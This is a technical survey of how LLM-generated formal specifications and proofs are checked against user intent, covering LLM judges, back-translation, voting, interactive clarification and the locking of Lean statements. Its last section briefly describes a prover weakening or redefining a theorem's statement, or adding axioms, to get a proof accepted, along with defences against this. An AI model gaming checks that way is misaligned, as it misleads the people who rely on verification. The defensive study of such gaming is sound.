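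Generating wrong outputs automatically helps only if they resemble real mistakes. In another problem from the same study, a program must choose a rectangle's sides from the available lengths to minimize the square of its perimeter divided by its area. The model's specification required the rectangle to be possible but didn't require it to be the best. Random changes to the right answer will mostly produce sides that aren't available or don't form a rectangle, so the specification will reject them and score well. It wrongly accepts only rectangles that are possible but not the best, which is the mistake a plausible program would make. For the same reason, Lahiri argues that changed outputs should reflect errors people and models actually make.

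Some requirements never appear in the recorded output. If a test for swapping two memory cells checks only those cells, it can't detect a missing frame condition, because the contract may allow any change to a third cell that the test doesn't check. A list of outputs also can't show that a limit on running time is missing.

The tests can also contain the same misreading as the specification. If a model misreads "remove duplicates" and writes both the contract and its tests, the contract will get a perfect score. GPT-4 misread this request in the collection that Lahiri tested in 2024. The tests revealed the error because people who knew which reading they wanted had supplied the expected outputs with the problem.

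## Can language models check a specification against its requirement?

A test examines a specification only on the cases its author thought of. A language model can compare the specification with the requirement directly, without tests or a correct program. Researchers have tried four designs, each of which depends on an assumption that can fail:

| Design | How it works | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
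| Direct judge | One model reads the requirement and the specification and says whether they match | Knowing the requirement doesn't distort how the model reads the specification |
| Blind back-translation | One model describes the specification in ordinary language, and another compares this description with the requirement | The description is accurate and complete |
| Agreement | A model formalizes the requirement several times, and a solver looks for versions that match | Wrong versions rarely match one another |
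| Three-way consistency | A model tries to rebuild the description, the contract and the code from one another | The three don't share a mistake |

### A judge that reads both texts

Agarwal and colleagues tested a direct judge on 527 Verus specifications for contest problems. GPT-5.3-Codex had written the specifications and also judged them. The researchers compared its verdicts with the results of their tests:

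| | Passed every test | Failed a test |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accepted | 310 | 49 |
| Judge rejected | 26 | 142 |

The judge rejected 74% of the specifications that failed a test, and about one in seven of the specifications it accepted was faulty. Some of its 26 apparent false alarms may be real faults that the tests missed. The 49 false acceptances are more certain, because each specification gets a known case wrong.

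LLM judges also mark specifications as wrong when only the wording differs. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) used Claude Opus 4.5 to judge Lean translations of logic problems, with a prompt that listed common equivalences, such as "not (A or B)" and "not A and not B". A hand check of 50 cases still found equivalent statements that the judge had marked as errors. It also found six real errors that the judge had missed, including some where one predicate had been replaced with another.

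Harder material makes the verdicts less reliable. In *ProofPatch*, Che, Xu and colleagues (2026) had Qwen3.5-122B judge about 1,500 Lean statements, most of them textbook exercises, and its overall accuracy was 84.5%. On 143 statements from graduate-level mathematics, it objected to 78, and 38 of those objections, nearly half, were false alarms.

Che and colleagues also ran mechanical checks that searched for a counterexample to each statement and tried to derive a contradiction from its hypotheses. These produced 47 objections, of which 45 were correct. But even with a further check for unnecessary hypotheses, they found only about 8% of the unfaithful statements. Most of the rest were true and consistent but didn't match the informal text, so nobody could recognise them as unfaithful without reading it. Adding the mechanical evidence to the judge's prompt didn't make the judge more accurate.

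Comparing the statements part by part can catch omissions that an overall impression misses. In *Fyan* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026), a model breaks the informal statement into objects, hypotheses and claims before receiving any Lean. A program divides the Lean statement in the same way, the model pairs up the parts, and the program gives the whole statement the grade of its worst pair. If the text assumes x > 0 and x < 1 but the Lean statement assumes only x > 0, the second condition has no match and counts as an omission.

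Zhao and colleagues compared this audit with a direct judge on 300 statements, half of which experts had labelled inconsistent with the text. Both used the same model. The direct judge missed 27 of the 150 inconsistent statements and raised 8 false alarms, while the audit missed 19 and raised 39.

The researchers then rechecked every statement against a stricter standard and moved 56 from "consistent" to "inconsistent". With the new labels, the direct judge missed 75 inconsistent statements and the audit missed 46. This comparison favours the audit, which they had designed around the same standard, and 36 of the 56 statements are equivalent to the text by some argument. But 8 are not equivalent, although the experts had labelled them consistent. One of the relabelled statements is vacuous. In the text, two permutations move no element in common, but the Lean version requires every element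 to be moved by exactly one of them, which contradicts another hypothesis.

### A description written without the requirement

A language model that has read the requirement "sort a list" is biased toward interpreting the contract as a description of sorting, and may overlook a clause that doesn't match. *claimcheck* presents a tool of the same name that tries to prevent this by dividing the check between two models. The first reads only the contract and describes its guarantees in English. The second reads that description and the requirement, but not the contract, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

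In one example, the requirement is to remove the front element of an array `a` and return the result as `c`. The contract's only guarantee is:

```dafny
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

A range in Dafny includes its start but not its end, so this range covers everything except the last element. For [5,3,7], the contract specifies [5,3], but the required result is [3,7]. The correct range is `a[1..]`. The faulty contract looks plausible to someone expecting one element to be removed, and code that removes the last element verifies against it.

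The describing model, which hasn't seen the word "front", writes that `c` contains all the elements except the last. The second model then compares two English sentences, one with "front" and the other with "last", and disputes the contract.

The method depends on the quality of the description. If the describing model omitted a clause or misstated the range, the comparison would assess a different contract from the actual one. Even an accurate description can fail to reveal a fault, as happened with the contradictory hypotheses about Fresnel integrals.

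### What the benchmark measures

The *claimcheck* benchmark has 3,234 items, each pairing a requirement with a contract or theorem statement. Of these, 362 are contracts in Dafny and 2,872 are statements of competition mathematics in Lean, Isabelle and Rocq.

Researchers usually make faulty items by damaging correct ones. A judge can then score well by noticing which items look edited, without understanding what they mean. To prevent this, the benchmark includes 1,029 faithful items that were edited without changing their meaning, for example by merging two `ensures` clauses with "and" or by adding a double negation. A judge that rejects every edited item will therefore get more than half of the 1,854 faithful items wrong. Each Dafny or Lean rewrite has a machine-checked proof that it is equivalent to the original, while the Isabelle and Rocq rewrites follow general laws of logic.

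The score is the average of two rates: the share of faithful items that the judge accepts and the share of faulty items that it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50. Here are the results with Claude Haiku 4.5 writing the descriptions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge:

| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct judge | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Direct judge with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
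| Back-translation, judge also sees the contract or theorem | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Blind back-translation | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

The full method beats the plain direct judge by 8.2 to 9.8 points and the baseline in the second row by 4.2 to 6.0 points. The second comparison is fairer because the full method's judge also receives the list of harmless rewrites and common faults.

Most of that gain comes from fewer false alarms. On Lean, the share of faithful statements accepted rose from about 70% to 87%, but the share of faulty ones accepted also rose, from 4.1% to 11.6%. Someone who wants to catch as many faults as possible might therefore prefer the direct judge with the list, despite its lower score. On Dafny, the tool improved both rates.

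The ablations, which change one part of the tool at a time, support the explanation that knowing the requirement biases the reading. When the describing model also saw the requirement, the score fell by 0.8 to 3.0 points. The loss was entirely in faulty items, where the tool's catch rate fell by 6.0 to 8.8 points. Removing the description step lowered the score by 2.8 to 6.0 points, measured on the variant whose judge also sees the contract or theorem. Leaving some of the benchmark's own rewrites off the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list wasn't serving as an answer key.

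The gain nearly disappears with a strong judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 91.4 to 94.8 as a plain direct judge and 92.2 to 95.6 with the list. Adding back-translation changed its score by less than a point in every language. A weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, gained 18.6 to 25.2 points over its plain baseline. These runs used the variant whose judge also sees the contract or theorem, so the fully blind version might still help a strong judge a little. But on the three mathematical languages, a single call to Gemini scored higher than the full two-step method with Claude Sonnet 4.6, so a better judge is probably worth trying before a more elaborate procedure.

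The benchmark may also be too easy to separate strong judges. In Isabelle and Rocq, most faulty items state the opposite of the original theorem, and every item is short. According to the same paper, an earlier project, Mathesis, compared a round trip with a direct judge on hand-labeled Lean statements written by models. The direct judge had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.85, against 0.65 for the round trip. That comparison used DeepSeek-V3, an older model, but the errors in the statements arose naturally, which is closer to real use.

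### Why voting fails

Another approach is to ask the model to formalize the requirement many times and keep the most common answer. A solver groups equivalent formulas, so they count as the same answer even if they are written differently. This works if correct attempts agree and incorrect ones differ from each other, but a model often repeats the same mistake.

Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, give an example from HumanEval. Problem 135 asks for the largest position in a list whose number is smaller than the one just before it, or −1 if there is no such position. In the list [6,0,1,2,3], only position 1 qualifies, because 0 is smaller than 6. Call such a position a *drop*. Here are two formalizations, with r as the result:

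The correct specification is "r is the last drop, or r = −1 and there is no drop." The specification "r = −1, or r is the last drop" is wrong because it allows r = −1 even when there is a drop.

The wrong version is too weak because it always permits −1. The mistake is easy to overlook because this version also accepts the right answer on every list. In 30 attempts, Qwen3.6-Flash wrote something equivalent to the wrong version 8 times and to the right version 5 times, so voting selects the wrong one. The selected specification accepts a program that stops its search one position too early and returns −1 for [6,0,1,2,3].

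More attempts don't help. If the model writes the wrong version 27% of the time and the right one 17% of the time, a larger sample makes the wrong version more likely to outnumber the right one.

### Formalizing in two languages

Dai and colleagues try to make such shared mistakes less likely by having the model express the requirement in two differently structured languages. They first collect ten formulas the model has written for the task. A program cuts these into pieces, which become the building blocks of two small languages specific to that task.

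One language might build the formula "if p then q" from two blocks, "if p then …" and "q", where "…" marks a gap to fill. The other might build it from three blocks, "if … then …", "p" and "q". The model then can't translate the formula by replacing blocks one for one. A solver chooses how to divide the formulas into blocks so that none of the original ten can be translated this way. Both languages must also be able to express all ten, since any of them might be right.

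The model then writes ten specifications in each language. The tool accepts one only if a solver proves it equivalent to a specification in the other language. In the example about drops, the matching pairs were correct.

Dai and colleagues tested the method on 161 problems from HumanEval+ and 175 harder ones from LiveCodeBench. They compared it with voting and with a *round trip*, which translates a formula into ordinary language and back and keeps it if the result is equivalent. A specification counted as correct if it permitted every right output tested and rejected every faulty program. The figures for correctness and faulty programs are averages over GPT-5.4 mini and Qwen3.6-Flash with and without reasoning:

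| Problems | Method | Accepted specifications that are correct | Faulty programs rejected | Problems with an accepted specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | Voting | 52% | 93% | 73% |
| HumanEval+ | Round trip | 49% | 89% | 65% |
| HumanEval+ | Two languages | 60% | 99% | 30% |
| LiveCodeBench | Voting | 43% | 77% | 49% |
| LiveCodeBench | Round trip | 28% | 69% | 52% |
| LiveCodeBench | Two languages | 57% | 96% | 9% |

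The figures for faulty programs cover only specifications that permit all the right outputs. The method raised the share of correct specifications by a relative 12.0% on HumanEval+ and 42.9% on LiveCodeBench, compared with the better alternative for each model.

About four in ten accepted specifications still failed the correctness test, some only because the solver timed out. On LiveCodeBench with Qwen3.6-Flash, every accepted specification that permitted all the correct outputs also rejected all the faulty programs. The failures there therefore came from rejecting a correct output or leaving the solver undecided, which is less dangerous than permitting a wrong output.

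However, the method produces no specification for 70% of the problems in HumanEval+ and 91% of those in LiveCodeBench. Dai and colleagues respond that the model's initial attempts contained a correct formula for only 39% and 13% of the problems, respectively, so the other methods must be accepting wrong specifications for many of the rest. That is a good argument for preferring no answer to a wrong one, but it also means that the method can do little when a model rarely formalizes the requirement correctly.

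Using the two new languages reduces shared mistakes but doesn't eliminate them. On HumanEval+, two wrong specifications were equivalent 25.2% of the time when both were in the ordinary language and 21.9% of the time when one was in each of the new languages. On LiveCodeBench, the rate fell from 10.1% to 5.7%. Most of the remaining false acceptances occurred when none of the initial formulas was correct, since both languages are built from those formulas.

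Building the languages carefully seems to matter. Splitting the initial formulas at random instead, and making one language from each half, reduced the share of correct specifications by 15% in relative terms. The full method uses about 1.4 times as many tokens as voting.

### Code, contract and description

Sun, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Clover*, introduced the idea of checking three artefacts against one another. Clover takes a program, its contract and a short description in ordinary language, and makes a check in each direction between each pair:

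| From | To | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Contract | Dafny proves that the code meets the contract |
| Contract | Code | GPT-4 writes new code from the contract, and five tests compare it with the original |
| Description | Code | GPT-4 writes new code from the description, and the same tests compare it |
| Description | Contract | GPT-4 writes a new contract, and Dafny tries to prove it equivalent |
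| Contract | Description | GPT-4 writes a new description and compares it with the original |
| Code | Description | GPT-4 does the same from the code |

Clover accepts the program only if all six checks pass. Given up to ten attempts at each check, it accepted 52 of 60 correct textbook programs and rejected all 240 faulty variants, all of which would have passed Dafny alone. It also rejected 9 programs from an existing collection, 6 of which were faulty.

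For the 60 variants with a weakened contract, writing a new contract from the description exposed every fault, while writing a description from the contract exposed only 13. GPT-4 noticed contradictions between two descriptions but often ignored omissions. The second check is an early form of blind back-translation, and the *claimcheck* results suggest that newer models do it much better.

Later work has mostly developed parts of this scheme. *claimcheck* took its Dafny contracts from Clover's programs and focused on comparing descriptions. Dai and colleagues took the round trip in their experiment from a 2026 project by Amrollahi and colleagues, which uses a solver to compare formulas instead of comparing descriptions. The clinical-trial study described earlier used a proof to compare two models' readings.

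Clover's six checks help less than six independent checks would, because programs that pass one tend to pass the others. Clover accepted 75% of correct programs on one attempt, whereas the checks' separate acceptance rates would multiply to 59% if they were independent. Multiplying the checks' error rates is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how often a faulty program passes all six.

### How three artefacts share a mistake

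Suppose a user asks for the second-largest number in a list and wants the largest number below the maximum. For [7,7,3], that is 3. A model instead takes the request to mean the number in second place after sorting, and writes:

| Artefact | Content | Result for [7,7,3] |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Sort the list from largest to smallest and return the second entry | 7 |
| Contract | The result equals the second entry of the sorted list | 7 |
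| Code | Sorts the list and returns its second entry | 7 |

All six of Clover's checks can pass even when the model has misread the requirement, because each starts from an artefact that already contains the misreading. Keeping the user's own words as the description helps only if the model reads them differently when it rebuilds the contract. If it usually repeats the misreading, the rebuilt contract will usually match the faulty one.

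Suppose the model makes this misreading one time in ten. If it derived each of the three artefacts from an independent reading of the request, all three would contain the misreading one time in a thousand. If it derived all three from a single reading, they would all contain it one time in ten.

Clover's experiments don't test this case. Every faulty variant left at least one of the three artefacts correct, so there was always a contradiction to find. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an edge case missing from all three artefacts, but they expected this to be rare and hadn't seen it. The 8 wrong formulas in 30 attempts suggest that it may be common for some requirements.

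### The costs of each kind of error

Zhao and colleagues argue that a false acceptance does much more harm than a false alarm. A false alarm sends a statement back to be formalized again. After a false acceptance, the system locks the faulty statement, proves it, and builds later proofs on it without checking it again. They therefore accept more false alarms to catch more faults.

This argument is convincing for a library that many other proofs depend on, but false alarms can cause harm. A model may respond to one by changing a faithful contract and introducing a fault, and people who receive too many may stop reading them carefully.

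Suppose 100 of 1,000 contracts are faulty and a judge has the error rates that Agarwal and colleagues measured. It will flag 74 faulty contracts and about 70 good ones, and accept the other 26 faulty ones. A reviewer who reads only the flagged contracts reads about 144 instead of 1,000, and about half of those are faulty. About 3% of the accepted contracts are faulty, compared with 10% of the original set. That rate may be low enough for an internal helper function, but it is too high for the outermost contract of a cryptographic library.

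A judge's objection is more useful to a reviewer than its acceptance, because the reviewer can check the objection. The programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study usually rejected a postcondition after working through an input that it handled wrongly, and a judge can suggest such an input. A reviewer can confirm or dismiss an objection like "The contract returns [5,3] for [5,3,7]" in a few seconds. An acceptance gives the reviewer nothing similar to check, so reviewers still need to read important contracts in full.

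Disagreement can also show that the requirement is unclear. In HumanEval's problem 154, a program must check whether a word, or any rotation of it, occurs inside another word, but the problem statement doesn't specify the result if the word is empty. When Dai and colleagues had a model formalize this directly, the largest group of attempts gave "yes" for an empty word, so voting would have selected that reading without anyone noticing the ambiguity. In the two constructed languages, all ten attempts in one gave "yes" and eight of ten in the other gave "no". Both readings are reasonable, and only the person who made the request can choose between them.

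## How can a tool find out what the user meant?

Lahiri argued in March 2026 that the user is the only final authority on a specification, and that a tool should therefore learn as much as possible from each question it asks.

Asking the user what the output should be for an example input can distinguish two readings of a request only if they give different outputs. For instance, a user's request to remove duplicates from a list could mean keeping one copy of each repeated element or removing every copy. For [1,2,3,2,4], the first reading gives [1,2,3,4] and the second gives [1,3,4], so the user's answer would show which one they meant. Asking about [1,2,3] would not help, because both readings leave it unchanged.

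Lahiri's contract for the second reading requires the result to contain every number that occurs exactly once in the input and no other numbers. This forbids [1,2,3,4], but it still allows [4,3,1], which changes the order, and [1,1,3,4], which repeats a number. The user may also care about order and repetition.

### From tests to special-purpose languages

Lahiri describes a range of specifications, from single examples to complete languages:

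| Specification | What it covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The inputs somebody tried | A few answers from the user |
| Contracts that run with the program | Every input the program actually receives | Slower programs, and faults that appear only in use |
| Contracts for a verifier | Every permitted input | A proof, and formulas that are harder to read |
| A special-purpose language | Everything the language can describe | A new language and compiler for each field |

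Even specifications that take less effort can be useful. In one experiment Lahiri cites, contracts written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. He recommends starting with tests where models are likely to disagree about a request, and spending more effort on coverage where reliability matters.

### Questions about a single input

TiCoder, which *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced, looks for such disagreements. A language model writes many candidate programs and many tests, each with an input and a proposed output. TiCoder runs every program on every test, shows the user the test that divides the programs most evenly, and discards the programs that conflict with the answer. If a test has p programs that pass and f that fail, its score is

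> min(p, f) / max(p, f).

If six programs pass a test and four fail it, the test scores 4/6, and either answer eliminates at least four programs. A test that every program passes scores 0.

Lahiri describes an exchange in which a user asks for the elements that two lists share. TiCoder first proposes the output [2,3] for the lists [1,2,3] and [2,3,4], and the user approves. This eliminates programs that always return an empty list, which GPT-4's Dafny contract for a similar task allowed. TiCoder then proposes [2,2] for [1,2,2] and [2,2,3], and the user rejects it, so TiCoder discards programs that keep duplicates.

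Lahiri takes the rejection to mean that each shared element should appear once, which would give [2]. But a program that leaves out every repeated number, and so returns an empty list here, would also be consistent with both answers. A second version of TiCoder asks the user for the correct output, which would rule out that program too.

Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, tested both versions with 15 programmers. Lahiri calls them professional developers, but nine of the 15 were academics. Each participant did three short tasks, using a different assistant for each. A task had one correct program and four faulty ones from GPT-3.5, and the participant had to find the correct one:

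| Assistant | Correct judgements | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Shows all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds |
| First asks whether two proposed outputs are right | 84% | 284 seconds |
| First asks for the right output on two inputs | 64% | 254 seconds |

Only the increase from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and each assistant had just 15 attempts. The researchers also chose the tests in advance so that each would catch one or two faulty programs. So the study is good evidence that well-chosen tests help people judge code, but it doesn't show how often TiCoder would find such tests by itself.

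To test TiCoder on more problems, Fakhoury and colleagues replaced the user with a reference program that always gave the right answer. On 427 Python problems, GPT-4's first suggestion was correct 67% of the time. This rose to 82% after one yes-or-no answer and 84% after five. When the prompt included all the benchmark's own tests and the tool asked no questions, the figure was 81%. One well-chosen question improved accuracy about as much as several ready-made tests, at least with a model from that period and a user who never makes mistakes.

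### Questions before the specification

A tool can also ask its questions in ordinary language before anyone writes a specification. Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Specifications*, tested this in October on the 189 Lean tasks in VERINA. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked up to three or ten questions and wrote a clearer description, which another model, or the same one, turned into a Lean specification. The answers came from a simulated developer, also Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had the reference specification and the tests. It answered in ordinary language and was not allowed to give away any Lean. These are the numbers of specifications that passed:

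| Model that wrote the Lean | No questions | Up to 3 | Up to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 112 | 124 | 124 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 113 | 122 | 122 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 120 | 121 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 114 | 109 | 106 |

None of these changes is statistically conclusive. Even in the best case, GPT-5.6 with three questions, 24 tasks improved and 12 got worse. Part of the loss for Claude Sonnet 4.6 came from invalid Lean. When it asked no questions, 162 of its specifications compiled, compared with 147 when it could ask up to three and 145 when it could ask up to ten.

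The experiment used a simulated developer instead of human users, and it was probably more precise and consistent than most people would be. Benchmark tasks also already have fairly complete descriptions, so questions might help more with vague requests.

### A formal sentence the user can read

TiCoder can ask only about differences among its candidates, so it can't ask about a misreading they all share. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (Councilman, Fu et al., 2025) reports such a case in Ansible, a language for configuring remote computers. A request to copy a file from one path to another could mean copying it within the remote machine, from the machine running Ansible to the remote machine, or the reverse. The researchers meant the first, but when they prompted six models, every program copied the file from the machine running Ansible to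 the remote machine.

Their system, Astrogator, has the user confirm a formal sentence in a small language that resembles English. For example:

`move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`

The sentence names the machine at each end, so a reader can see which interpretation it expresses. It leaves out technical details that the user may not know. If the user asks for the Python library numpy, the sentence is `install numpy`, and a hand-built knowledge base supplies the package name, which is `python3-numpy` on Debian. Astrogator then checks a model's program against the sentence and lists any further assumptions for the user to confirm, such as that a certain user account exists.

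Councilman and colleagues tested the checker on 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. It accepted 277 of the 334 correct programs (83%) and rejected 856 of the 926 incorrect ones (92%). About 80% of the accepted programs were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs.

Of the 70 incorrect programs Astrogator accepted, 49 came from the file-copying task. They copied from the wrong machine, but would give the right result if the file there had the right contents. Astrogator listed this as an assumption, but in the experiment nobody reviewed the assumptions. Some others came from a gap in the formal language. The sentence "if the file doesn't exist, create it" doesn't forbid changing a file that does exist, so Astrogator accepted programs that always overwrote it.

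The researchers wrote all 21 formal sentences themselves and didn't test whether users understand them. They expect language models to do the translation, which may be difficult. *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026) reports on another small language, for exploring "what if" questions about data. Three models, including GPT-5, wrote 1,215 specifications in it, and only 52% matched the intent on the first attempt. Of the 578 that were wrong, 58 failed to compile, so the compiler would have missed most of the mistakes.

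### Repairing code, contract and tests together

A conflict between a model's code and its contract can also reveal a choice that the request left open. *Assured Automatic Programming via Large Language Models* (Mirchev, Costea and colleagues, 2024) presents ProofRover, a tool that repairs both together. In the paper's example, a model has to write code that finds the first odd number in an array. The code returns the number's position, or −1 if there isn't one, but the contract guarantees that the returned position always holds an odd number, which is impossible for [2,2,4].

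ProofRover separates the facts that the code and contract agree on from those that conflict, and has a language model repair only the conflict. Here, both agree that everything before the returned position is even. The repaired contract guarantees an odd number only if the returned position is inside the array. The code now verifies, but a method that always returns −1 would also verify against this contract.

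A user's test can expose this weakness. If the test requires a non-negative result for [2,3,4], the repaired contract is too weak to guarantee that, so ProofRover has to strengthen it. Tests can also specify behavior that the request left out. If the user's test requires −1 for [2,2,4], the tool adds that guarantee. If it requires −3, the negative of the array's length, the tool changes both the contract and the code.

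On 60 Dafny programs that conflicted with their contracts, ProofRover repaired 37% on average, compared with 21% and 29% for two simpler ways of prompting the same models. On 253 programs that met their contracts but not their tests, it repaired 30%, barely more than the simpler methods' 27% and 28%.

Contracts improved much more when the tool also had to satisfy the user's tests. Without tests, repairing the code and contract raised the share of altered outputs that the contract rejected only from 48% to 51%. With tests, the share rose from 27% to 88% among the programs the tool could repair. The code in this second group had already passed verification against the contracts that rejected only 27%.

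ProofRover ends by translating the contract back into ordinary language for the user to inspect. Mirchev and colleagues tested these descriptions by giving them to a model. The model produced more programs that verified from the descriptions than from the original requests, which they attribute partly to information about algorithms and loop invariants in the descriptions. Such information helps a model write a proof, but the test doesn't show that a person would notice a wrong choice such as −1. The *claimcheck* results are better evidence of how accurate such descriptions are.

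### Requirements from a standards document

For some software, the requirement is a published document. Internet standards, for example, describe in prose and diagrams how the bytes of a message must be arranged. *3DGen* (Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to translate 20 of these descriptions into 3D, a small language for message formats. A separate tool then turns a 3D specification into C code, with a proof that the code is memory-safe and accepts exactly the messages the specification allows.

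Because 3D is a small language, a solver can usually find a message that one candidate specification accepts and another rejects, or prove that there isn't one. This is a more thorough version of TiCoder's search. In the experiment, eight formats had several candidates that passed every test, and for seven of them the candidates didn't all mean the same thing.

3DGen still needs a way to determine which messages are valid, and Fakhoury and colleagues used Wireshark, a program for analysing network traffic. With Wireshark's classifications, 3DGen produced a passing specification for 9 of the 20 formats. For the other 11, the researchers found that Wireshark didn't enforce everything in the standards. After two of the researchers corrected the classifications by hand, 3DGen succeeded on all 20.

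Those corrections required judgement. The standard for RTP, an audio and video format, defines version two but doesn't explicitly say that a program must reject other versions. Wireshark accepts them, GPT-4's specifications rejected them, and the researchers sided with GPT-4.

Experts had already written 3D specifications for seven of the formats. The solver proved two of the generated specifications equivalent to the experts' versions. In three other cases, the expert had made a mistake, such as a field that was two bytes too short. The remaining two generated specifications, for TCP and IPv4, were too weak. Both had passed all their tests, and only the comparison with the experts' versions revealed the problem.

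### What questions cannot settle

A user can't volunteer a requirement they haven't thought of. As Councilman and colleagues point out, a request to create a file usually leaves out its contents, owner and permissions. A question can prompt the user to think about permissions for the first time, but the tool needs a way to find that question. TiCoder finds its questions by comparing outputs, so it wouldn't ask about running time. Requests to change existing software leave even more unsaid. Lahiri notes that the intent behind "add caching" also includes the program's current behaviour, most of which the user would never think to mention.

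Different users may also want different things. If a company asks a tool to remove duplicates from a customer list, the sales team may want to keep one entry per customer, while the fraud team may want to remove every customer who registered twice. An example such as [1,2,3,2,4] can show the teams that they disagree, but they still have to decide what they want. One person's intent can also change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (2026), a benchmark of clarifying questions, includes simulated users who express themselves badly, change their minds without saying so and have limited patience.

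Finally, approval is worth little if the user isn't attentive. One task in the TiCoder study was to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. When participants saw 0 proposed as the answer for [1,2,4,6], all of them correctly approved it. When they had to supply the answer, half wrote 3. Some of those who approved 0 might therefore have approved 3 if TiCoder had proposed it. People did reject wrong proposals in another task, but each had only two to judge. Formal contracts are harder to judge, and programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study recognised only about half of the incorrect ones.

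In TiCoder, a single wrong answer discards every correct program. If a user answers each question correctly 95% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, the correct programs remain after two questions 90% of the time, but after ten only 60% of the time. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues therefore consider it essential that users can skip a question when they aren't sure.

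## How is a proof tied to the agreed statement and to the program that runs?

After a user approves a specification, a model can still submit a proof of a different statement, or a proof about code other than the code that runs. Comparing files can catch a changed statement, but a mismatch with the running program is harder to detect because what runs also depends on a compiler, an operating system and a processor.

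### What "checked in Lean" means

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. A month later, Xena listed four questions to ask before believing that a result is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a post on a small website, puts the same questions to the site's own 26 Lean files:

| Question | What can answer it |
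|---|---|
| Does the Lean statement match the informal one? | A person who reads Lean |
| Does the code compile? | A large enough computer |
| Does the proof use only the stated axioms? | Lean, with one command |
| Does a second kernel accept the proof? | An independent checker |

Xena gives a short Lean version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't match the real theorem. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ is not equal to cⁿ. Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. The statement still compiles, because Lean accepts definitions of false statements, but no proof of it will compile. Mistakes that make a statement too weak are more dangerous. If this one had required positive numbers but also required n to be a multiple of 4, it would be true and a proof would compile, but it would cover only a case that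 Fermat himself settled.

Of the 290 OpenAI results that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI published the code as a companion to the paper and never claimed that it proved the conjecture. But a reader who hears that the paper "has a Lean proof" will probably assume that Lean checked the conjecture. Artificial Wasteland found the same problem on a smaller scale. Six kernels accepted all 26 of its files, yet thirteen statements on its pages went beyond what the files prove.

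Reading the statement can also take a lot of work. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The statement's file imports more than 250,000 lines of AI-generated Lean, and about 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. The mathematician who writes the Xena blog hasn't met anyone who claims to have checked all the definitions of the unusual groups called sporadic groups. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, which is still unproved, depends on more than 10,000 lines beyond Lean's standard mathematics library.

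Xena considers the existence of Axiom's proof by far the best evidence that the classification is stated correctly. If the definition of a sporadic group described some other group, the real one would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false and the proof would have failed. But a definition that is too broad only makes the list longer, which makes it easier to prove that every finite simple group is on it. So somebody still has to check the 5,600 lines for definitions that are too broad.

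Compiling the code is simpler in principle, but it can require unusually powerful hardware. Anthropic asked the same mathematician to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem. He ran the code in a sandbox because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. His machine soon ran out of memory, and he declined to comment on the result until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

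### Locking the statement

A prover that is free to edit the statement may weaken it to get a proof accepted. The usual safeguard is to keep the statement in a separate file that only a person may change. For Fermat's Last Theorem, the approved file could contain:

```lean
theorem fermat (a b c n : ℕ)
    (ha : 0 < a) (hb : 0 < b) (hc : 0 < c) (hn : 3 ≤ n) :
    a ^ n + b ^ n ≠ c ^ n := by
  sorry
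```

The word `sorry` marks a missing proof. The model writes its proof in another file, and a tool called *comparator* checks one file against the other. According to Lean's page on the tool, a short configuration names the "challenge" file, the "solution" file, the theorems to compare and the axioms that the solution may use. If the model adds the hypothesis that n is a multiple of 4, the two statements differ and comparator rejects the solution. The comparison must also include the definitions behind the statement. Otherwise, a model could keep the theorem's wording but redefine one of its terms, as with the empty `IsMax`.

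The list of permitted axioms covers assumptions that don't appear in the theorem's statement. Ordinary Lean mathematics uses three built-in axioms, `propext`, `Quot.sound` and `Classical.choice`. If a model proves a theorem by adding a fourth, the wording of the theorem stays the same, but Lean's command for listing axioms shows the addition. NASA JPL's *Zero-Axiom Policy*, written for the L4YAML project, allows only the three built-in axioms, forbids `sorry` anywhere in the code and requires a proof that every function terminates. However, Lean's command doesn't list the theorem's own hypotheses, such as the one-gibibyte limit in lean-zip, so a reader has to find those in the statement.

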